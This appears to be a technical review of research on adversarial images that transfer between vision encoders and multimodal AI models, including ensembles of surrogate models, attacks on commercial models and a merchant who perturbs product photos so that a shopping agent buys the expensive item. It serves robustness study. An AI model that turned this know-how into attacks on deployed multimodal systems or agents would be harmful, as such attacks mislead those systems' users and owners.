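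The table gives the percentage fall in CIDEr on COCO, a standard captioning dataset, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The number beside each victim is its CIDEr score on unaltered images.

| Images built on | CLIP (126.5) | FARE (117.9) | AdvXL-H (108.4) | AdvXL-G (110.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 98% | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| FARE | 65% | 84% | 3% | 5% |
| AdvXL-H | 12% | 18% | 59% | 14% |
| AdvXL-G | 10% | 15% | 14% | 58% |

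The results give limited support to Malik and colleagues' conclusion that images transfer well within each group and poorly between groups, because only one transfer is large. FARE's images lowered CLIP's score by 65%. CLIP's images lowered FARE's by 3%, much less than the images from either AdvXL encoder did, although FARE is derived from CLIP and not from AdvXL. AdvXL-H's images also lowered FARE's score by more than they lowered AdvXL-G's. At half the budget, FARE's images lowered CLIP's score by 30%, while the AdvXL images lowered CLIP's by about 3% and FARE's by 5% to 7%.

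The grouping looks better once we allow for each victim's own robustness by dividing the drop in its score from transferred images by the drop from a white-box attack. Images made with one AdvXL encoder do 24% of the white-box damage to the other, 18% to 22% to FARE, and 10% to 12% to CLIP. On VQAv2, a set of questions about images, the figures are 16% to 17% between the AdvXL encoders and 5% to 11% outside the pair. These gaps are small for experiments on about 500 images with no error bars. On VQAv2, images made with AdvXL-H at 4/255 even raised CLIP's accuracy by a point.

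The firmest result is that adversarial images crafted on CLIP and FARE had little effect on the AdvXL encoders, at most 5% on captioning and 1.6 points of accuracy on question answering. Switching to an AdvXL encoder would therefore have helped a model's owner defend against attackers who use a single CLIP-type surrogate.

Network type can't explain the divide, because both groups are vision transformers. A smaller AdvXL model, AdvXLCLIP-L, even has the same ViT-L/14 size as CLIP.

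Most transfers failed even though all four victims started with the same language model, Vicuna-7B, and the attack used its gradients. Training had adjusted each copy of Vicuna alongside its own encoder, so the copies were no longer identical. The failures support Malik and colleagues' claim that transfer depends mainly on the encoder, but no two victims share an encoder, so the matrix alone can't show that a shared encoder is enough.

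### An attack with five surrogates

The same appendix also reports an ensemble attack in the usual sense, with surrogates that include ViT-L/14, ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-L (a convolutional network) and SigLIP. The perturbation budget was 16/255, with 50 steps of 1/255. Malik and colleagues asked each victim to describe 100 altered images, and GPT-4 judged whether each description identified the main object. The LLaVA versions with AdvXLCLIP-L and AdvXLCLIP-H, which skip the ImageNet stage of AdvXL's training, were right 10% to 12% more often than the best of the other robust models.

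The appendix does not state whether the victims' encoders were held out of the surrogate ensemble, but the list of surrogates suggests that only some were. The list includes neither AdvXLCLIP encoder, so those victims appear to have been held out. It does include ViT-L/14, which is probably the CLIP encoder that ordinary LLaVA contains and that FARE was made from. The attacker therefore had surrogates closely related to some victims but not others, and the victims without a related surrogate did best.

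In white-box attacks on captions at 8/255, the LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-L kept a CIDEr score of 53, while the one with FARE kept 18. A model that withstands attacks on its own weights this much better should also withstand transferred attacks better, so the LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-L might have done best whichever surrogates the attacker used.

### Robust surrogates reach further

In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same asymmetry with a different attack. They attacked only the vision encoder, pushing the image's patch features as far as possible from their original direction. The surrogates were ordinary CLIP ViT-L/14, FARE, and TeCoA, another adversarially trained version of CLIP. The victims included LLaVA with each of these encoders and three multimodal models with other encoders: MiniGPT-4, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL. They limited perturbations to 8/255 between versions of CLIP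 and 16/255 for the other victims. The scores are CIDEr on COCO.

| Images built on | LLaVA with CLIP | LLaVA with FARE | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 102.4 | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 100.4 | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.1 | 11.0 | 96.4 | 102.7 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 48.6 | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

This experiment also compares victims that share an encoder but have different language models, which Malik's matrix does not. Adversarial images made using CLIP reduced LLaVA's score to 3.7 and reduced OpenFlamingo's, which pairs the same encoder with another language model, to 3.6. A shared encoder was thus enough for the attack to succeed almost completely on both.

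Adversarial images made with ordinary CLIP as the surrogate lowered the scores of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL by only 6% and 5%, while those made with FARE lowered them by 33% and 27%. Someone who tested only ordinary CLIP would therefore have concluded that the two models' encoders give excellent protection. FARE has the same architecture as CLIP and was trained to keep its features near CLIP's, so the attacker did five or six times as much damage without finding a surrogate from a new family.

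None of these victims was adversarially trained. On Malik's AdvXL encoders, which were, FARE's images reduced performance by only 3% to 5%, at half the budget. Images made with an adversarially trained surrogate therefore seem to work against a wide range of ordinary encoders, but much less well against other robust ones.

The linear formula can't produce this asymmetry, because in it the damage from a transferred attack divided by the damage from a white-box attack equals the cosine between the two gradients, which is the same in both directions. In Malik's matrix, the ratio is about two thirds from FARE to CLIP and 4% from CLIP to FARE. These ratios are rough because caption scores don't fall in proportion to the loss, but the gap is far too large for the victim's robustness alone to explain. The surrogate must also affect the kind of pattern the attack finds.

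Mei and colleagues' explanation is that adversarial training makes FARE insensitive to faint, fine-grained noise, so an attack on FARE has to make larger changes to the features that carry meaning, which other encoders also depend on. An attack on ordinary CLIP can succeed with noise that happens to work on CLIP. When they tracked how far patch features moved during each attack, images built on FARE moved CLIP's features a long way within the first steps, while images built on CLIP hardly moved FARE's.

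This fits what Ilyas et al. and Demontis et al. found with classifiers, since adversarial training discourages a model from using fragile patterns and tends to make it smoother. The feature maps confirm that the difference arises inside the vision encoder, but they don't show which patterns in the image cause it, so they mostly repeat the result they are meant to explain.

Part of the asymmetry in Malik's matrix may come from the attack procedure. The attack drops images once they have fooled the surrogate, so images built on CLIP, which is easily fooled, probably got fewer runs than those built on AdvXL. Mei and colleagues gave every surrogate 100 steps and found the same pattern between CLIP and FARE, so the difference in runs can't be the main cause.

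In Mei's results, LLaVA with FARE fell to 48.6 on images built on FARE but to 25.1 on images built on TeCoA. A white-box attack, which uses the victim's own encoder, should do at least as well as a transferred one if it finds the most damaging image. This one evidently didn't find it, perhaps because it maximises the change in features instead of the error in the caption. The ratios above divide by the white-box result, so they are only as reliable as that attack.

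### Encoders that give poor surrogates

Mei and colleagues also reversed the roles, building adversarial images on the encoders of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL and testing them on 1,000 COCO images at 16/255. The attacks reduced the CIDEr scores of the models they were built for to 9.1 for mPLUG-Owl2 and 19.3 for Qwen-VL, but had almost no effect on other models.

| Images built on the encoder of | Scores of the other victims |
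|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL 131.8, LLaVA 114.5, OpenFlamingo 84.5 |
| Qwen-VL | mPLUG-Owl2 128.3, LLaVA 119.4, OpenFlamingo 86.0 |

Some of these scores are higher than the unattacked scores in the earlier experiment, probably because the two experiments used different samples of images. The small differences therefore mean little, but none of the scores suggests serious harm. VT-Attack, an earlier attack on vision encoders, produced the same pattern.

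Robustness can't explain the low transfer here, since attacking each model through its own encoder ruined its performance. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that two encoders can respond to largely separate sets of adversarial patterns, at least under these two attacks. The low transfer also limits what an attacker can gain from copying one modern multimodal model's encoder to attack other models.

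Family labels would not have predicted the difference between Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-4, whose encoders are both related to the surrogate, CLIP ViT-L/14. Mei and colleagues list Qwen-VL's encoder as CLIP-bigG, a very large CLIP model, yet images built on the surrogate lowered Qwen-VL's performance by only 5%. The same images lowered MiniGPT-4's performance by 43%. Its encoder comes from BLIP-2, which uses a separately trained member of the CLIP family.

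Mei and colleagues argue that the encoders of large multimodal models change so much during further training that their features no longer resemble those of the public models. They support this with a two-dimensional plot in which patch features from LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL form separate clusters. The plot is weak evidence because separately trained encoders have no common coordinates. Their features can form separate clusters even if one set is just a rotated version of the other, and two such encoders would be equally vulnerable to the same image. The failed transfers are much better evidence that the encoders differ.

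If further training is the cause, an owner could make a public encoder less like its parent by training it inside the multimodal model, without starting from random weights. Testing this would require attacking the same encoder before and after that training. Comparing Qwen-VL with LLaVA doesn't isolate the effect of training, because their encoders also differ in size and original weights, and the rest of the system differs too.

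### Do the models look at different parts of the image?

Zhang and colleagues propose a different reason for failed transfers. They argue that models rely on different parts of the same image, so an attack that concentrates on the patches important to the surrogate may miss those important to the victim.

To measure this, they ranked the patches of each image by importance to each model and compared the top 20%. They calculated overlap by dividing the number of patches in both sets by the number in either. SigLIP's overlap averaged 0.156 with CLIP ViT-L/14 and 0.095 with the smaller CLIP ViT-B/16. These values are very low, given that two sets chosen at random would have an overlap of 0.111 (4% of all patches shared, divided by the 36% they cover together).

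But the result for LLaVA undermines this explanation. The overlap between its importance maps and those of CLIP ViT-L/14, the encoder it contains, was 0.112, almost exactly chance. Yet Mei and colleagues found that images built on this encoder destroy LLaVA's captions. An attack can therefore transfer almost perfectly between models whose importance maps agree no better than chance, so low overlap between SigLIP and CLIP is weak evidence about whether attacks will transfer between them.

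The importance maps may still help an attacker decide where to use the budget. Zhang and colleagues used Grad-ECLIP, which marks the patches that contribute most to the match between an image and its caption. Its maps overlapped with LLaVA's by 0.223, about twice the chance level. Hiding the patches it marked also removed more of the important words from a victim's caption than hiding the same number of random patches.

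The patches that VT-Attack disturbed most had an overlap of only 0.130 with the Grad-ECLIP patches, and the attack reached 41% of the most relevant patches. In one example, much of the disturbance fell on the background instead of a person's face. The paper reports that its own attack, which favours the regions Grad-ECLIP marks, transfers better than earlier encoder attacks to victims with varied architectures.

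If that is right, an unlike encoder gets some of its apparent protection from inefficient attacks. Mei and colleagues' tests on image retrieval show how much the attack method can matter. The model searches for the text that matches an image, and the attack succeeds if the right text doesn't come first. With ordinary CLIP as the surrogate and ALBEF, a model outside the CLIP family, as the victim, three attack methods succeeded 17%, 22% and 28% of the time. Replacing the surrogate with FARE raised the weakest method's success rate from 17% to 35%. The victim was always ALBEF, so the measured protection changed considerably even though any distance between ALBEF and CLIP was fixed.

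### What else changes with the encoder

Changing the victim's encoder while keeping the attack fixed can show that an attack built on a particular surrogate does less damage to one victim than to another. It rarely shows why, because the encoders in these studies differ in several ways at once.

The largest complication in Malik's transfer matrix is that three of the four encoders were adversarially trained. The AdvXL encoders in the matrix also differ from CLIP in size, training data and objective; they learned from captions first and then from ImageNet labels. The matrix omits AdvXLCLIP-L, which would have made a cleaner comparison. It is the same size as CLIP, learned only from images and captions, and gives LLaVA nearly the same COCO score on unaltered images (120.3, against 121.3 for CLIP, in the paper's main experiments). Its robustness would still have differed from CLIP's.

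Mei's retrieval tests partly separate the effect of training from that of architecture. One victim was a CLIP model that had the same kind of training as the surrogate but used a convolutional network instead of a transformer. The attack with ordinary CLIP as its surrogate succeeded 44% of the time on this victim and 17% on ALBEF. Yu and colleagues' gradient measurements were consistent with this result. Mei's comparison does not separate the effect of training data from that of the training objective, because ALBEF differs from CLIP in both. Images made with FARE narrowed the gap, succeeding 55% of the time on the convolutional CLIP and 35% on ALBEF.

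Image handling is another possible cause. Malik and colleagues retrained FARE at 336 pixels to match CLIP's input, but comparisons between complete systems such as LLaVA and Qwen-VL have no such control. In a separate experiment, they added random noise to adversarial images before showing them to a LLaVA with ordinary CLIP. Although the encoder was unchanged, the similarity between the features of the adversarial and clean images rose from 0.53 to 0.71, and the scores recovered from near zero to about the level of the robust models. Resizing or cropping might have a similar effect, which would look like an effect of the encoder in a swap experiment.

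The attacks in these experiments are also untargeted, so the matrices probably understate how well an unlike encoder protects against an attacker who needs a specific wrong answer.

Clean accuracy also affects the comparison, because if an encoder produces poor captions on unaltered images, its score has less room to fall. Malik and colleagues tested a small vision transformer trained adversarially on ImageNet alone, which gave LLaVA a COCO score of only 77 on unaltered images. A white-box attack at 4/255 lowered that score by 31%, compared with 38% for FARE, so the small transformer appears more robust by percentage. But under attack, LLaVA still scored 67 with FARE, compared with 53 with the small transformer.

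The choice of encoder can lower a model's scores more than the transferred attack does. On AdvXL-H's adversarial images at 8/255, LLaVA with ordinary CLIP scored 111.8 on COCO, slightly more than LLaVA with AdvXL-G scored without an attack. On TextVQA, which tests reading text in images, accuracy without an attack was 44% with CLIP and 24% with AdvXL-G.

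## Experiments that add surrogates to the attack

In most of the swap experiments, the attacker used one surrogate at a time, and some victims were barely affected. But an attacker who can download CLIP can also download several dozen other models. Whether an unlike encoder still helps against that attacker depends on how fast the victim's resistance falls as the ensemble grows, and on which models the ensemble contains.

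### Sixty-four classifiers

Chuan Liu and colleagues collected 64 public image classifiers, from AlexNet to vision transformers, and drew random ensembles of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. The seven held-out victim models came from three architectures missing from the collection, Swin transformers, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt. They altered 100 images, targeting each of five wrong answers (cat, car, ship, deer and bird) in turn, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 40 attack steps.

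Success rose roughly in a straight line when they plotted the ensemble size on a logarithmic scale:

success = α log T + C

Their plots use base-2 logarithms, so C is the success rate with a single surrogate and α is the number of percentage points the attacker gains by doubling the ensemble. They report gains of over 30 points against classifiers. If they measured these gains from one surrogate, the attacker gains an average of at least 5 points for each of the six doublings.

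The fitted line is a fair but imprecise summary. Its mean squared errors, between 0.0023 and 0.0040, correspond to typical errors of 5 or 6 percentage points, about what chance would produce with 100 images. Results for small ensembles vary widely with the models drawn, while large ensembles overlap, since there is only one way to draw 64 models from 64. The paper describes the victims' loss as falling exponentially with T, but it fits the loss with straight lines on the same logarithmic axis, which describe a much slower fall.

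The two constants describe different kinds of protection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack on a victim related to the surrogates succeeds 40% of the time with one surrogate (C) and gains 10 points with each doubling of their number (α). It reaches 100% with 64 surrogates. If a victim unlike the surrogates has the same α but a C of 20%, the attack succeeds 80% of the time with 64 surrogates and needs 256, four times as many, to reach 100%. The gap between the two victims stays at 20 points until the attack on the first reaches 100%.

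If the unlike victim had half the slope, the attack would succeed 50% of the time with 64 surrogates, and the line would reach 100% only at 65,536, far more independent encoders than exist. A low α therefore protects an owner much more than a low C, and an experiment with one surrogate measures only C. The line must also level off, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. Two victims with similar rates near the top may be close only because of that limit.

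Chuan Liu and colleagues say that, for a given target, α depends only on the victim, and that victims of the same architecture share the same α. Seven victims from three architectures are weak evidence for that rule. The victims and surrogates were also all trained on ImageNet, so they differed only in architecture. If models trained on the same photographs learn the same fragile patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues argued, this experiment tested only the weakest kind of difference between models.

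Even so, differences in architecture alone lowered the attack's success rate by 14 to 21 points on victim models less related to the surrogates. In a comparison of attack methods that apparently uses the same ensemble, the best method succeeded 77% to 79% of the time on a ResNeXt and 58% to 65% on a Swin transformer and a ConvNeXt. The ensemble contained several ResNets, the closest relatives of ResNeXt.

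Untargeted attacks quickly reached 100% success at larger budgets, so such differences could hardly appear. The researchers had to cut the budget to 2/255 to see any trend.

### Victims with other training or added defences

The researchers then showed adversarial images built on the ImageNet classifiers to three multimodal models, LLaVA-1.5, DeepSeek-VL and Phi-3-vision, which differ from the surrogates in training data, objective and architecture. All three resisted the attack better than the classifiers had. The attack's success rate started similarly low on each model, but how quickly it rose as surrogates were added differed considerably, and Phi-3-vision resisted best.

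These three models would have seemed equally safe in a test with only one surrogate. But the differences in slope can't be attributed to the encoders alone, because the victims also have different language models and prepare images differently, and either can stop an altered feature from changing the answer.

Attack success also rose with the number of surrogates on six defended classifiers. Two were adversarially trained. The other four clean the image before classifying it: one reduces the number of colour levels, one applies JPEG compression, one (HGD) uses a network trained to remove adversarial noise, and one (DiffPure) uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. With large ensembles, success rose by more than 20 percentage points on the adversarially trained models, more than 30 on DiffPure and more than 70 on HGD. Most attacks can still fail after a 30-point gain if the success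 rate started low.

No surrogate in those ensembles had a defence. Mei and colleagues made attacks from a single surrogate transfer better by using an adversarially trained one. Combining many ordinary surrogates seems to have a similar effect, perhaps because a pattern that fools all of them can't rely on the peculiarities of any one.

### Twelve encoders against commercial models

For their last experiment, Chuan Liu and colleagues replaced the classifiers with 12 public encoders and altered each image to move its features towards those of a target picture. Eleven of the encoders were versions of CLIP and one was SigLIP. All were vision transformers except for one convolutional network. The encoders varied in size and training data, but all had learned by matching images with captions.

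The table averages their success rates over the five targets and also gives the rate for cars, the hardest target.

| Victim | Average at 8/255 | Average at 16/255 | Car at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL Plus | 58% | 86% | 54% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 86% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 86% | 52% |
| Hunyuan-Vision | 47% | 84% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 44% | 84% | 52% |
| Pixtral Large | 39% | 78% | 49% |
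| Llama 3.2 90B | 38% | 79% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 73% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32% | 78% | 50% |

According to the paper's summary, the attack succeeds over 90% of the time on GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo and over 80% of the time on the other commercial models. On the two GPT models, this holds at 16/255 for cats, ships and birds but not for deer or cars. On Claude 3.5, only the cat target exceeded 80%, at 91%, while birds came to exactly 80%. Cars were no harder than ships when the surrogates and victims were ImageNet classifiers, so the difficulty with cars doesn't seem to come from the object itself.

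These figures come from a lenient test, in which GPT-4 checks only that the victim's description mentions the target. A description that mentions a ship would count as a success even if it also included what the photograph really shows, or called the picture noisy or distorted. The researchers' stricter test rejects descriptions that mention noise or distortion, but visible noise still passes if the victim doesn't mention it. At 8/255, the lenient test gives rates about 10% higher than the strict one. The paper gives no strict results for 16/255, the budget used for the 90% claim.

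Doubling the perturbation budget to 16/255 reduced the gap between the most and least vulnerable models from 26 points to 13, partly because attack success rates cannot exceed 100%. At the larger budget, 27% of the attacks on Claude 3.5 still failed, about twice the 14% that failed on Qwen-VL Plus. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the hardest model to attack at the smaller budget, but Claude 3.5 was the hardest at the larger one. Someone who compared the models at only one budget might therefore have chosen the wrong one for the other.

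The companies keep the encoders in their commercial models secret, so this table can't show which victims were unlike the surrogates. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested. The attack's behaviour still carries over. At 8/255, success on these victims rose with the number of encoders much as it had with the number of classifiers.

### When averaging stalls

A larger ensemble can also make it harder for the attack to optimize the image. Chuan Liu and colleagues measured the average gradient of ensembles of 1 to 30 classifiers after ten steps of a standard attack. The average gradient shrank as they added surrogates, until it was close to zero and the image stopped improving. They call this gradient conflict.

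The surrogates' gradients partly cancel, which shortens the combined gradient. In the cosine illustration, the attacker scaled it back up to the full budget. The standard attack also compensates, by normalising the gradient before each step and then moving every pixel by a fixed amount, so the shortening itself probably doesn't weaken the attack. But the direction left after so much cancellation may be mostly noise and may change from one step to the next, so that the steps undo each other.

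Other methods avoid the problem. The one that Chuan Liu and colleagues used for their main results adjusts the image slightly on each surrogate in turn and takes the total change as its direction. This favours changes that work on all the surrogates. They found the straight-line trend only with methods that reduce the conflict between surrogates. With the standard attack, success also rose with the number of surrogates but stayed lower.

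Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, had much less trouble with plain averaging. They averaged the classifiers' raw outputs instead of their losses and ran untargeted attacks at 16/255. With 20 classifiers, the attacks had an average success rate of 93% across eight held-out victims, compared with 73% with four. Conflict between surrogates may matter less when the attack is untargeted and the budget is large. With only four surrogates, the method that Chuan Liu and colleagues preferred did no better than plain averaging in Yang's tests.

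Yang and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between their surrogates' gradients. It averaged only 0.0055 among four convolutional classifiers, yet adding the fourth still raised the attack's success rate on defended victim models from 31% to 35%. This is further evidence that gradients that look unrelated at one step can still add up to a working attack over many steps.

If an owner tests a new encoder with a standard attack that uses 30 surrogates and the attack fails, the encoder may have resisted it, or gradient conflict between the surrogates may have stalled the optimiser. Checking whether the image fools the surrogates themselves would help to separate the two explanations.

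### More surrogates or more varied ones

All 20 of Yang's surrogates were convolutional networks. The victims included two other convolutional networks and two vision transformers. With four surrogates and the basic attack, success averaged 90% on the convolutional victims and 53% on the transformers. With all 20, it averaged 99% and 86%. Going from four to 20 convolutional surrogates thus cut the gap from 37 points to 13.

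With four surrogates, the transformers withstood the attack about five times as often as the convolutional victims did. With 20, they withstood it fifteen times as often, because almost every attack on a convolutional victim succeeded. The transformers kept their relative advantage, but it is of little use to a defender because they were still wrong on 86% of attacked images.

A better attack method could replace most of the extra surrogates. Four surrogates with the strongest method in the study reached 85% on the transformers, nearly matching 20 surrogates with the basic method. Adding surrogates helped less after about 20, in a test that went up to 40.

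Variety within the convolutional networks made a modest difference. Yang and colleagues compared four surrogates from one family with four from different families. The mixed set averaged 60% on the two transformers, ahead of 57% for the best single family (DenseNet) and 45% for the worst (VGG). They then started from three convolutional surrogates and tried several choices for a fourth, with these success rates:

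| Surrogates | DeiT-B (transformer) | PiT-B (transformer) | MobileNet-v2 (convolutional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three convolutional networks | 58.8% | 66.3% | 96.1% |
| Plus ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 69.9% | 97.2% |
| Plus DenseNet-201 | 66.9% | 73.8% | 96.9% |
| Plus ViT-B, a transformer | 84.4% | 77.9% | 97.1% |
| Plus CaiT-S, a transformer | 93.8% | 84.0% | 96.8% |

Adding a convolutional fourth surrogate raised the attack's success on DeiT-B by 5 to 8 points, while adding a transformer raised it by 26 to 35. That one transformer helped about as much as the 16 additional convolutional surrogates had helped against the other two transformers. This matches what the cosine illustration predicted when the ensemble includes a model from the victim's family. Including a transformer would have removed most of DeiT-B's protection.

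Studies of adversarial transferability often average over victims that are also surrogates, which hides lower success rates on other models. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.8% for a plain ensemble of four convolutional networks, but that average includes the four surrogates, on which the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. On the nine other victims, the average was 52%. Success was 32% on a plain vision transformer (ViT), 53% to 68% on three other transformers, and 21% on DiffPure. With an ensemble this small, architecture matters more than the account of shared fragile features alone would suggest, even among models trained on the same images.

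Tests on CLIP encoders use models closer to those inside multimodal systems. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) computed a universal perturbation, a single pattern that an attacker can add to any image, with a budget of 12/255. They drew surrogates from pools of 1, 16, 32 and 64 CLIP-type encoders. The table gives the share of performance that the victim models lost. The first column averages the loss over eight classification datasets and nine held-out encoders, and the other columns measure it by CIDEr score on COCO.

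| Pool | Nine encoders, classification | BLIP-2 | OpenFlamingo | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 19% | 34% | 9% | 12% |
| 16 | 69% | 45% | 40% | 21% | 23% |
| 32 | 74% | 53% | 47% | 24% | 25% |
| 64 | 76% | 64% | 53% | 30% | 29% |

On the nine encoders, each doubling of the pool added about 5 points up to a pool of 16, and the next two doublings added 4 and 2. The caption scores of the multimodal models show no such slowdown, so it may be due as much to the measure as to the attack. On VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs, all four models lost less with the largest pool than with the second largest, and MiniGPT-4 lost only 4% to 7% whatever the pool size.

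MiniGPT-4 takes its encoder from BLIP-2, yet it lost less than half as much on captions as BLIP-2 did. The components after the encoder must account for much of that difference. LLaVA, which contains the best-known CLIP encoder, also lost less than BLIP-2. How closely an encoder is related to the surrogates is a poor predictor of how whole systems rank here.

Huang and colleagues excluded the victims' own encoders from the surrogate pool but included similar ones. Every victim's encoder belongs to the CLIP family or, like SigLIP, was trained in much the same way. The results therefore show how quickly adding surrogates improves the attack on unseen encoders that resemble many in the pool. They don't show what would happen to an encoder unlike any in the pool.

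In both studies, the attacker benefited from a large pool of surrogates without running all of them at every step. Yang's attack used four surrogates per step. Choosing them at random from a pool of 20, instead of using the same four throughout, raised its average success rate from 73% to 88% with the same amount of computation. It also raised the rate at which the attack changed the one-word answers of two multimodal models, from 40% to 52% for Qwen and from 39% to 50% for ChatGLM. That test used 100 images and counted any new label as a success, so a more general word for the same animal would have qualified.

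Huang's attack favoured the encoders that the current pattern had fooled least. With a pool of 16, using one encoder per step worked about as well as using all 16, and took 0.3 days of processor time instead of 8. Choosing encoders at random gave 66.9% instead of 69.2%, so careful selection added about 2 points, compared with 21 from the larger pool. The attack most often chose vision transformers with varied training data. Transfer again worked better in one direction, since transformer surrogates could fool convolutional victims but convolutional surrogates did badly against transformer victims.

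An attacker can also combine encoders that were trained in different ways. According to *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), an earlier attack, MPCAttack, added two surrogates to the usual CLIP models: the encoder of InternVL3-1B, which comes from a multimodal model, and DINOv2, which was trained without captions. In the paper's experiments, three older attacks all succeeded more often when given the same two surrogates.

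This is the most direct threat to an owner who relies on a differently trained encoder, but the comparison increases both the number and the variety of surrogates, so adding two more CLIP models instead might have produced part of the gain. If the victim's encoder comes from the InternVL line, the attacker's mixture also includes a related model. Even with the mixture, M-Attack, an older attack, succeeded only 43% to 67% of the time on six open multimodal models.

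How the attacker uses the surrogates can matter more than their number or variety. In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), an attack with three CLIP surrogates succeeded 81% of the time. With fewer surrogates, its success rate fell to as low as 60%, but the new method with a single surrogate still beat an older attack with three (46%). A version that uses less compute reached 72% with three surrogates, slightly more than MPCAttack's 70% with six. Comparing success rates across different attacks therefore doesn't isolate the effect of ensemble size, and a defender's estimate of α holds only for the attack method that produced it.

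### Misleading a shopping agent

Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, tested an attack on AI agents that shop from screenshots. The attacker is a merchant who alters the product photograph of an expensive item so that an agent told to buy the cheapest item picks the expensive one. Their benchmark has 200 scenarios, each with one expensive and one cheap item, and the perturbation budget is 8/255. The attacker must know the page's layout, which makes the test easier than attacking a real shop would be.

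With Qwen-VL as the only surrogate, the attack made GPT-4o choose the expensive item 13% of the time. With LLaVA-1.6 alone, the rate was 16%. Using both raised it to 41%, adding MiniGPT-4 raised it to 43%, and adding InternVL as a fourth surrogate raised it to 45%. On unaltered images, GPT-4o chose the expensive item 2% of the time.

The two surrogates together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Qian and Kang suggest that attacking what CLIP-based models have in common is enough for most of the transfer. The later gains of 2 points each are too small to mean much with 200 scenarios. If they are real, they suggest that InternVL, the surrogate with the most independent encoder, added hardly anything to the others. But InternVL was added last, so the experiment doesn't show what it would have added to Qwen-VL alone. The gains don't follow a logarithmic line, because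 the first doubling of surrogates added 28 points and the second added 4.

In a separate probe of different victim encoders, the attack succeeded 82% of the time on CLIP ViT-L/14, 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. This is the order we would expect if using an unlike encoder gave protection. However, 82% is also the paper's white-box result on an agent that uses Qwen-VL. Qian and Kang don't say whether it is the same measurement, but if it is, the probe compares an attack on a known model with attacks on unknown ones. In that case, success would also have dropped on a CLIP model with different weights, and only part of the fall of 30 to 43 points would be due to how unlike the encoders are.

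Comparing the other three encoders with each other is safer, though the gaps are only 6 or 7 points each. Qian and Kang call the probe preliminary and ask readers to treat it as indicative rather than definitive. They also count SigLIP as a true non-CLIP encoder, whereas Chuan Liu and colleagues listed it among their CLIP models.

### Where ensembles fail, and how far they reach

Some kinds of attack have failed to transfer with any ensemble that researchers tried. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, found that images optimised to make multimodal models comply with harmful requests worked on the models under attack but hardly at all on others, unless those were nearly identical. This may be because complying with a harmful request also depends on the language model's behaviour, whereas a victim can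 misname an object because its encoder produces the wrong features. The result doesn't show that the same victims would resist an attack designed to make them misidentify what is in an image.

Of the visual systems tested so far, human vision is the least like the surrogate models. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) used an ensemble of convolutional networks to make adversarial images, then showed them to volunteers for less than a tenth of a second. The perturbations shifted the volunteers' choices towards the attacker's class. People make many mistakes anyway with so little time, so the effect might have disappeared if the volunteers had looked for longer.

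In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that altered images still influenced people who could look at them for as long as they liked. Participants saw pairs of altered images and were asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. They chose the image that the attack had pushed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on the 0–255 scale. The bias was small, and a shift in forced choices is a much weaker effect than mistaking a vase for a cat. In terms of the cosine illustration, the overlap between human vision and an ensemble of networks is low but not zero, so a machine encoder trained, like those networks, on photographs from the web is unlikely to have no overlap with the ensemble.

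## Tests against commercial multimodal models

Companies don't disclose which vision encoders their commercial multimodal models use. A researcher attacking such a model can count how often it misdescribes an image, but can't check whether its encoder is unlike the surrogates. A low success rate could also result from the company's software resizing the image or cutting it into tiles before encoding it. The model may also refuse to describe the image, or say little except that it's blurry. The success rate also depends on the instructions given to the language model that judges the answers.

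### How judges score the same caption

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, altered images to make the victim model describe a chosen target picture, and scored these attacks in two ways. For the first, they labelled each target picture with keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake", and GPT-4o checked the victim's description for those words or similar ones. For the second, the victim described both the altered image and the target picture, and a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Any rating above 0.3 counted as a success.

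Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a vase to pass for a child eating cake, and the victim model replies "a child sitting at a table with a balloon" (an invented caption). One keyword in three matches, so the attack passes the most lenient keyword test, which requires a quarter of the keywords, but fails the tests that require half or all. For similarity, the judge is instructed to score descriptions with the same general theme from 0.3 to 0.5, and descriptions of the same subject with details missing from 0.5 to 0.7. If the judge gives this caption 0.4, the attack succeeds under the 0.3 threshold but fails under the 0.5 threshold that other researchers use.

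Other studies make the judge choose between two options. *VCP-Attack*, by Zhao, Du and colleagues, tests a targeted attack by giving a judge model only the victim's caption and having it choose whether the caption is closer to the original image or to the target. The judge answers twice, with the options in both orders, and the attack succeeds only if the judge chooses the target both times. The balloon caption would pass easily, since it mentions a child and no vase.

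The threshold matters a great deal in practice. Li, Zhao and colleagues reported these success rates for their attack on 1,000 images:

| Similarity needed | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 87% | 76% | 19% |
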